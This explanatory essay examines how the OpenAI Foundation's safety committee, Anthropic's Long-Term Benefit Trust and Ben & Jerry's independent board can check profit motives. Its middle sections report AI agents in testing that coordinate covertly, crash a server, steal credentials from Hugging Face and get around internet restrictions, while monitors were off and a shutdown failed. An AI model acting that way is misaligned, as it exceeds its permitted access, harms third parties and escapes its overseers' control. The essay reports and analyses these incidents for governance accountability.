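If the company's board approved a release that the mission clearly ruled out, the Foundation could replace those directors, but that would take six votes. Only two of the Foundation's directors, Kolter and Christiano, don't sit on the company's board, so at least four of the others would have to vote against themselves or their colleagues. However, directors who sit on both boards should be better informed than the independent directors of 2023 were.

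The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026, meeting a one-year deadline to have a second director who serves only on that board. He also joined the safety committee and may observe the company's board meetings without voting. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the company did not want a compliant committee.

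Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects their appointment to a possible stock market listing. Both banks are also OpenAI customers, and the company profiles them on its website. A majority of the company's directors must be independent. The company meets this condition if independence only means not working for it, since Altman is the only director who does. But its own board decides whether a business relationship compromises a director's independence.

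Members of the safety committee serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When lawyers in Musk's lawsuit asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The Foundation can oversee the company well without doing research itself, but it needs people who can question what the company's researchers tell it. Under the 2025 conditions, it can demand staff and access to OpenAI's models free of charge.

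### What leaders and staff own

OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its people's equity comes from testimony and press reports, and some of the figures are old.

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring did not give him any. He would therefore lose much less money directly from a delay than most of his senior colleagues would. However, he has other investments that depend partly on OpenAI's spending. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the company, wrote to California's attorney general about Cerebras, a chipmaker that does business with OpenAI. According to ArcaMax, the coalition alleged that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, and called this evidence of self-dealing. Cerebras disclosed the holdings in its filing for a public offering, but their existence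 does not establish whether OpenAI's directors handled the conflict properly.

Brockman sits on neither board. His stake was worth $30 billion when he testified in May 2026, so a delay that lowered the share price by 2 percent would have cost him $600 million on paper.

Stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. That October, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI. The Foundation's stake has since risen in value by about half. If employees' shares rose as much, an average grant made at the October price would have been worth more than $2 million by September 2026. Staff who joined after the price rose have less money to lose, but also smaller gains to offset a fall.

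The Foundation has the most at stake. If the safety committee stopped a release and the share price fell by 2 percent, the Foundation would lose about $4 billion, four times the minimum it planned to spend on grants over the year starting in March. Its directors would not lose that money personally, and under the safety clause, the company's directors must ignore the loss because the Foundation is a stockholder like any other. But Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation has made health a priority and sees opportunities in Alzheimer's research. The Foundation's directors may find it hard not to count $4 billion less for such work as a loss to humanity.

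### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. The dismissal of Altman was at least an attempt to do so. Kolter gave better evidence against Weissman's view in May 2026, when he testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

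OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A one-week delay to a minor product would be weak evidence that the committee could delay a flagship model for three months.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, began with unreleased OpenAI models. Not For Private Gain's account draws on OpenAI's technical report and other investigations. AI agents meant to work separately had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

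About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble had not been running on these tests.

Several of these decisions concerned safety and security, but employees made them, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether any reached a director or the committee before the attack. The clause limits what directors may consider, so it doesn't help if an employee decides that a warning is not serious enough to pass on. It is also unclear whether money influenced anyone, since misjudgment would explain the decision to continue the test just as well.

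The attack also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The memorandum clearly allows the committee to halt a release, but these models caused the damage during testing. The committee's right to approve safety and security actions might cover a dangerous test, but that depends on a contract OpenAI has not published.

### Who ordered the pauses in 2026?

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI said it was responding both to the Hugging Face attack and to its finding that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

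Under the policy, OpenAI had promised to stop development at that level until it had adequate safeguards, but it stopped only part of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some of Astra's training and tests already met the new security standards, while many others remained on hold, along with OpenAI's largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run before the end of August. By September it had still not added specific safeguards for critical models to the policy, though it had promised to do so before any model reached that level.

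The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI had asked an agent to find obscure information without using the internet, and the agent got around the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown failed and that staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

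OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October, this time without a connection to the live internet. That restriction looks sensible, because OpenAI's security tests had found weaknesses in almost every service that still linked its training systems to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

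Executives probably ordered both pauses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes such decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and the committee only oversees them. OpenAI wrote only that "we" had decided on the September pause when announcing it. Neither the committee nor the Foundation is publicly known to have ordered either pause, although OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

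OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. But an executive who cared only about the share price might have ordered the same pauses, because another attack could have brought lawsuits and frightened away customers. A pause would be stronger evidence of commitment to the mission if nearly all of the danger fell on people outside the company.

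OpenAI's written promises have become less demanding where they are easiest to enforce. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with AI safety rules in California and the European Union. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking this framework, but the framework omits the promise to stop development at the critical level.

### Enforcement by two public offices

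Only the state and OpenAI are parties to the California memorandum. They must take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the arrangement without the other's agreement. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own Class N rights, which gives the state time to investigate and go to court. An employee or member of the public who discovers a breach can only report it, and an attorney general then decides whether to act.

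Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. The table combines its findings with later news and with details of Vince's role from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

| Condition | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano, appointed in September 2026 |
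| Audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors | Vince named as chair of the audit committee; full membership not public |
| Free staff and resources for the Foundation, as it reasonably needs them | Agreement not public |
| Publication of OpenAI's charter of principles | Still online, including a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to artificial general intelligence, and to help it; no public plan for doing so |
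| A yearly public report on progress towards the mission | First report due around late October 2026; none published by September |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general's office | Nothing public |

California also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created there and requires the company to keep its headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI even though this interest might make an attorney general hesitate to damage the company.

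### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to reverse the restructuring in court. His case against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft went to trial on 27 April 2026. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, Altman and Brockman to lose their positions, and more than $130 billion in damages to go to the Foundation. He lost the case in May, so OpenAI kept its structure and leaders, and the Foundation received no damages.

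Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission he had paid for. He had no right to enforce OpenAI's agreement with the state, so the verdict did not establish that the company was keeping its promises to the attorneys general. The trial still helped people who want to enforce the conditions, because Kolter, Taylor and Brockman had to answer questions under oath.

Bonta filed California's suit against both the company and the Foundation on 16 November 2026. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The complaint includes OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company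 out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's claims, as these reports describe them, rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which also apply to ordinary companies. None of the reports mentions the 2025 conditions. He may have chosen these laws because the evidence is easier to get. To prove a breach of the safety clause, the state would have to show what OpenAI's directors knew and considered, but it can try to prove misleading statements and unauthorized access largely from the company's public statements and incident reports. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models without deciding whether the directors put the mission first.

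The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the company and the Foundation would together owe $400,000. The court could count many more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Foundation, the charity that was supposed to prevent such misconduct, would bear some of that loss.

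### The delayed listing

Reports in July disagreed about whether OpenAI would list its shares in late 2026 or in 2027, and by early December it was still private. If it listed, the public would probably learn much more about what its leaders own. Staff would also find it harder to ignore the financial effects of the safety committee's decisions, because anyone free to sell could see within minutes how a halted release had changed the value of their shares.

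Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation need only $2 million in shares to sue over a failure to balance its interests, and many OpenAI employees probably own that much. No one has tested whether such a suit could enforce the stricter safety clause.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force if the company goes public. The company can't weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent, but nine of the eleven people who would decide on that consent also sit on the company's board. Economic Security Project reports that EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and to examine whether its governance is independent enough. The findings of both would be easier to act on before new investors buy shares.

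## Do Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges offset its equity incentives?

OpenAI put off listing its shares, but Anthropic went ahead in November 2026. In its prospectus, Anthropic said its way of dividing control had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The structure protects the company well from outside investors but much less from its founders and staff, who own a large part of it. Many of them have promised to give money away, but these promises don't necessarily make them care less about the share price.

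### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only on the directors assigned to it | No |
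| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain special matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund | None on general matters | Yes |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority of the seven decides how to use the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four founders can therefore decide any general shareholder vote. The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote stays the same even if Anthropic issues new shares or they sell or give away their own, so a bidder who bought every Class A share could not outvote them.

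Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was a trustee in 2023. By October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

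Even trustees without a technical background can get expert help, because they can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, according to thesythesis.ai's *The Filing*. But they can't stop a release themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust also could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. It has to work through the directors it chooses.

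### The seventh seat

News reports differ on how many directors the trust chooses. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* gives it four of the seven seats. According to the Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, the filing lets the trust elect three directors by itself. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The seventh seat also belongs to the trust's class, which brings the total to NPR's four, but the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the director it nominates.

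The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, so a founder can sit on the committee that limits the trust's power over the board.

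If the three-month delay in the opening example came to a vote, with the trust's three directors in favor and three others opposed, the seventh director would decide. If she voted against the delay, the trustees could not replace her without the committee's consent. The founders could not replace her with an ally either, because the trust makes the nomination. The sitting director stays if the two sides cannot agree on a replacement, so much depends on who holds the seat when the disagreement begins.

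The trust has less power over the board than Anthropic originally planned. In 2023 Anthropic's spokesperson said the trust would eventually appoint three of five directors, enough to give it a majority without anyone else's consent. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, points out that trustees who disagree with the board must go to the trouble of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

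The trust should become stronger as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will have staggered three-year terms. thezvi expects the trust to run the company at that point, but the founders may make the most important decisions about advanced AI long before then.

### How the founders and staff could end the trust

Anthropic never made the trust permanent. Under the original design, described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. NPR reports a different rule for the listed company, where ending the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

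The new rule protects the trust better against investors, because a single founder can now stop them from ending it. But if the founders agree with one another, they now need only an ordinary majority of shareholders to end it, instead of a supermajority.

Employees could help supply that majority, and thezvi concludes from the filing that they and the founders can together overrule the trust. Employees receive their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most would have the most say.

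Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard professor who studied company sales with Bebchuk, told NPR he could imagine a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, in which the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralize its control. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, so they had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, but they could also use their votes to help remove the trust.

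The need for all seven founders to agree is a serious obstacle, because one founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust. But one person may find it hard to hold out in a crisis. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman on a Friday and by Monday had signed the letter demanding his return. The founders, who left OpenAI together, are also longtime friends, which makes it less likely that one would openly side with outsiders against the other six.

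The founders and staff may never need to abolish the trust, because trustees who know that this group could remove them might avoid a confrontation, or save it for something far more serious than a three-month delay. An outsider would then see the trust always agree with management, without being able to tell whether the trustees were satisfied or cautious.

Amazon and Google don't take part in ordinary votes, but they have huge shareholdings in Anthropic and computing power that it needs. Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. thezvi puts its commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised another $107 billion through the listing and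 a private sale of shares. It can probably afford to delay one model by several months, but with these commitments it can't afford to let its sales stop growing.

### What a 1 percent fall costs

Each co-founder holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, according to the amended prospectus as reported by Financial Express. At the $83 offering price, each founder's shares are worth a little over $20 billion, so each loses about $200 million when the share price falls by 1 percent. If a founder keeps the pledge to give away 80 percent, about $40 million of that loss is personal, and the other $160 million is money that would have gone to causes the founder chose.

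| Holder | Value at $83 a share | Loss if the price falls 1% | Holder's personal loss | Loss to charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One co-founder, before the pledge | $20.2 billion | $202 million | $202 million | None |
| One co-founder, after the pledge | $20.2 billion | $202 million | $40 million | $161 million |
| All seven co-founders, after the pledge | $141 billion | $1.4 billion | $282 million | $1.1 billion |
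| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | None | None |

The founders are already so rich that even losing $200 million may matter little to them, so the pledge removes most of a financial incentive that may not have been very strong.

The founders also have to get used to swings much larger than 1 percent. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 13 percent on the second. Each founder lost about $3 billion on paper that second day, roughly fifteen times what they would lose in a 1 percent fall.

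Staff have less money than the founders but probably stronger incentives, since an extra million dollars can still change an employee's life. News organizations estimate the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, so a 1 percent fall in their value would cost staff about $2.3 billion. If the $232 billion includes the founders' holdings, the rest of the staff hold about $91 billion.

Faisal reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion to charity. That is between a tenth and a quarter of their holdings, depending on whether the total includes the founders. Most of the staff's equity therefore remains available for personal uses such as houses and retirement.

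Founders must hold their shares longer than other staff, so they will bear much of the financial loss if a dangerous release goes wrong in the first months. Other staff can sell more of their shares once Anthropic reports its 2026 results. An employee who knew of an undisclosed danger would have a financial reason to wait until then to raise it, although selling shares based on that knowledge would probably be illegal.

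### Donors still care about the price

Promising money to charity is different from giving up any interest in it. A donor who chooses the recipients still wants them to receive more, so the pledge reduces her incentive only to the extent that she values a dollar for her causes less than a dollar for herself:

Effective share of the loss = 20% + (80% × the value she puts on a charitable dollar)

If she values a charitable dollar at half of one she keeps, a 1 percent fall feels like losing 60 percent of $202 million, or about $121 million. If she values the two equally, the pledge doesn't change her incentive. She might even care more about the charitable money. If she believes that a health charity can save a life for $5,000, she would expect the $161 million to save about 32,000 people, and a delay that lowered the share price would feel much worse to her than losing money she could never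 spend.

Anthropic's founders seem likely to take such arguments seriously. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan got to know each other as students while discussing which charitable causes do the most good. People like this may have planned to give away most of their money even without a pledge. On the other hand, a founder who cares that much about strangers should also care about the people an unsafe model could hurt. This concern could make her cautious, but she would have it with or without a pledge.

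Pledging can strengthen employees' interest in a high share price. Anthropic matches their donations, by up to three to one according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). An employee with $1 million of shares who pledges half and gets the full match directs $2 million to charity and keeps $500,000. A 1 percent fall in the share price then costs her $5,000 and her charities $20,000, whereas before the pledge it would have cost her $10,000 and her charities nothing.

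At that rate, the share price matters more to her after the pledge if she values a dollar to charity at more than 25 cents of her own money. Someone who valued it at less would have little reason to pledge, since she gives up one dollar to send four to charity. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

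Giving shares away removes this incentive if the recipient sells them at once and invests in something else. But Pollard reports that the lock-up also stops many employees from giving away most of their shares before spring 2027.

### Do the pledges bind?

The founders' pledge, worth $112 billion at the offering price, is voluntary and revocable, as the title of Canelakes's article indicates. Breaking such a public promise would greatly embarrass the founders and probably lose them the trust of staff who had made their own pledges. But a promise that depends on reputation is easiest to break slowly, for example by putting off the donations for decades or by giving the shares to a foundation that the founder controls and that holds on to them.

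Founders of other companies sometimes keep their shares because selling would mean losing control. Anthropic's founders don't have that excuse for delaying their donations, because they could give away all of the promised shares now, lock-ups aside, and still have 50.1 percent of the general votes.

On 18 October, Anthropic itself committed 5 percent of its shares, about 847 million, to a new Public Benefit Fund, which may give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The company may not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. With the founders' pledge and the staff matching programme, this brings the stock promised to public purposes to roughly 20 percent of the company.

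Anthropic made the promise and owns the fund outright, but had not yet explained who would govern it. The fund's Class N shares don't vote, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it cannot choose directors. Nobody outside Anthropic benefits until the fund gives something away.

The fund also gains more from growth than an ordinary shareholder does. For every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline the company has not disclosed, the board may add another 2 percent of the shares. If the company's value rose from $1.4 trillion to $2.1 trillion and the board made one such addition, the fund's stake would grow from 5 percent, worth $70 billion, to 7 percent, worth $147 billion. Its value would more than double, while other shareholders would gain 50 percent.

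Charitable stock gives even a selfless director a reason to worry about the share price. A delay that lowered the price by 2 percent would take about $5.6 billion from the 20 percent set aside for the public. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of disaster cost other people an expected $10 billion. A director who ignored investors and weighed a dollar of either loss equally would still wait. If she put the chance at half a percent, the expected cost would be $5 billion, and she would release the model, sincerely believing that this was better for humanity.

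### What Anthropic did in 2026

The trust would face a real test if the trustees wanted to hold a model back and the founders wanted to release it. Nobody has reported such a conflict. Anthropic made some expensive decisions for the sake of safety or principle in 2026, but the founders appear to have supported all of them.

In April Anthropic restricted access to Mythos after tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, and kept the original for selected partners. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay Mythos, and that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if they disagreed, or if a rival were ahead. Anthropic was also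 still private, so it had no public share price to react, and selling a model with these abilities to everyone might have brought lawsuits as well as revenue.

The training delay announced on 30 November came after the listing, when the founders' shares had a visible price. thezvi had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, so even a six-week delay by Anthropic alone was more than some readers expected. But Amodei announced the delay, and there is no public sign that the trust asked for it. The cost is also hard to estimate, because Anthropic pays for much of its computing power whether it uses it or not, and may be able to use some of it to serve paying customers during the delay.

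Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon seems at first to be better evidence, because the company accepted a loss it could easily have avoided. It would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down in February, and the government designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. The contract at stake was worth $200 million, according to thesythesis.ai, or little more than 1 percent of the $16.8 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter. But the designation could have cost much more by driving away other companies that work with the government. A federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

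The refusal may also have helped Anthropic keep its staff. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told NPR that many people joined the company because of its emphasis on safety. She made the point while questioning its partnership with Palantir, a defence contractor whose software the military uses for targeting. If employees would have objected to the Pentagon's terms, the company had a commercial reason to reject those terms, since researchers are hard to replace. In this case, the people who could overrule the trust may have been protecting the mission without the trustees' help.

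In the same month, Anthropic loosened its safety policy and dropped a binding commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Critics say it removed the promise shortly before it became expensive to keep. Amodei's later defence of Anthropic's approach, in a September essay, suggests a different motive. He argued that refusing to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also called building it too fast reckless. A director could sincerely believe this, but the belief would also serve the financial interests of anyone with $20 billion in shares. Anthropic had the same founders and trust when it refused the Pentagon's terms and when it gave up the commitment, so the structure alone can't explain either decision.

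On 18 November, the day before trading began, critics published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and cited the February policy change. More than a thousand people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably had different reasons for signing. Their signatures are evidence of distrust in the company, but not of how the trustees acted.

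The charge that Anthropic is racing has better support. thezvi reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Trustees with no shares might still approve of racing, as shareholders would, if they believe that a careful company has to stay in front to do any good.

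## Do controllers without a financial stake serve a mission better?

A controller with no financial stake, such as one of Anthropic's trustees, loses no money when a delay lowers the share price. She has one less reason to favour profit, but she may still misjudge what the mission requires or lack the power to achieve it. Many Danish companies have done well for decades under such controllers, although their missions usually depend on profit. Few companies have asked such people to sacrifice profit for the public, and one attempt, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, went badly.

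### Too little or too much?

People usually worry that mission guardians will give in to investors, founders or staff. Weiss argues that even a guardian who cares only about society can do so. Suppose a product's benefits to society, minus its risks, are worth 5 now and would be worth 15 with an extra safety feature. The company is nearly out of money, and its main investor will stop funding it unless it releases the product now. If the guardian refuses, the company closes and society gets nothing, so she releases the product without the feature. Her choice is sensible, but society is 10 worse off than it would have been without the threat. A guardian who wanted to minimize risk above all else could ignore such threats, but Weiss thinks that attitude would also harm society.

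Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. A company can reward executives for profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity for rewarding guardians. If investors can't dismiss them either, guardians are accountable only to themselves. They might then both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter know of two companies that fully protected such guardians from investors, and they find double trouble at both: Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023.

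### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company.

To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to a board with eleven seats. Unilever chose the chief executive, who held one seat, and filled one other. The remaining nine went to independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one removed. Unilever controlled finance and operations. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. They also directed the company's charitable giving.

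For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the directors' account, they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept it open. But relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger had sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory Israel has controlled since 1967. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales there. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue, and in July 2021 the company announced it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

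The chief executive added to the announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the independent directors publicly objected. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law bars companies from refusing sales in the disputed areas while selling elsewhere in the country, so Ben & Jerry's could probably leave those areas only by leaving Israel.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by transferring to him the business in Israel and the disputed areas, with rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. Zinger, whose license had been about to end, could now sell there indefinitely as the owner. The directors did end their own company's role as his licensor, but they sued Unilever over the transfer, so they evidently did not consider the outcome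 a success.

The evidence that the directors defeated their own aim is therefore good, but the evidence of harm to investors is weaker. Fried and Reiter point out that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but they acknowledge that the company also published disappointing results then. The news story they cite for the fall has a headline blaming rising commodity prices. They also mention the later retirement of Unilever's chief executive, which their source links to a failed takeover bid and the arrival of an activist investor. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than a thousandth of a company worth about $150 billion.

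The dispute did cost Unilever money and take up its attention. After the directors sued, it agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. It also promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

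Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses, but he does not name the dispute or the side that hired him. Nobody disputes that Zinger got the business, but Fried's role gives readers a reason to check the paper's judgments about the directors, especially since much of its account of how the conflict developed comes from Unilever's court filings.

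### The fight over board seats

The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking their donations and public statements. In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. During the split, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January six of the board's eight members had left, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the remaining two had ties to Magnum or Unilever.

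A board that elects its own successors can't do so once all its members have left. In August Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, found through an executive search firm. They had worked in fields such as civil rights and economic justice, so the company does not seem to have picked people hostile to its mission. But no independent director remained to elect them. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Wells-Spackman (2026) reported Cohen's argument that the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance its agreement with Unilever required.

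The courts have not decided who is right. On 21 August a federal judge dismissed large parts of the former directors' suit but let several claims about control of the company continue. Magnum countersued in September, alleging that Mittal mistreated colleagues and channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyers say Magnum is trying to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights. She is also suing Unilever for defamation, and a judge said in October that he was unlikely to dismiss that case (Eslinger, 2026, *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY*).

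Cohen and Greenfield now want to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

If the courts uphold the removals, the directors were never as secure as Fried and Reiter suppose. Their answer is that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as though the directors could not be removed, and that the damage happened during those years. This is fair, but it leaves open whether the directors had too much power or only overestimated it. Although they could announce the end of a licence, they could not stop Unilever from giving Zinger the business.

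### How much can two failures prove?

Two failures out of two are limited evidence. If only half of all companies with fully protected guardians eventually broke down, a sample of two would still contain two failures a quarter of the time. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also worked tolerably for 21 years before it broke down. Fried and Reiter accept that other companies might avoid a breakdown indefinitely, and claim only that investors are taking a serious risk.

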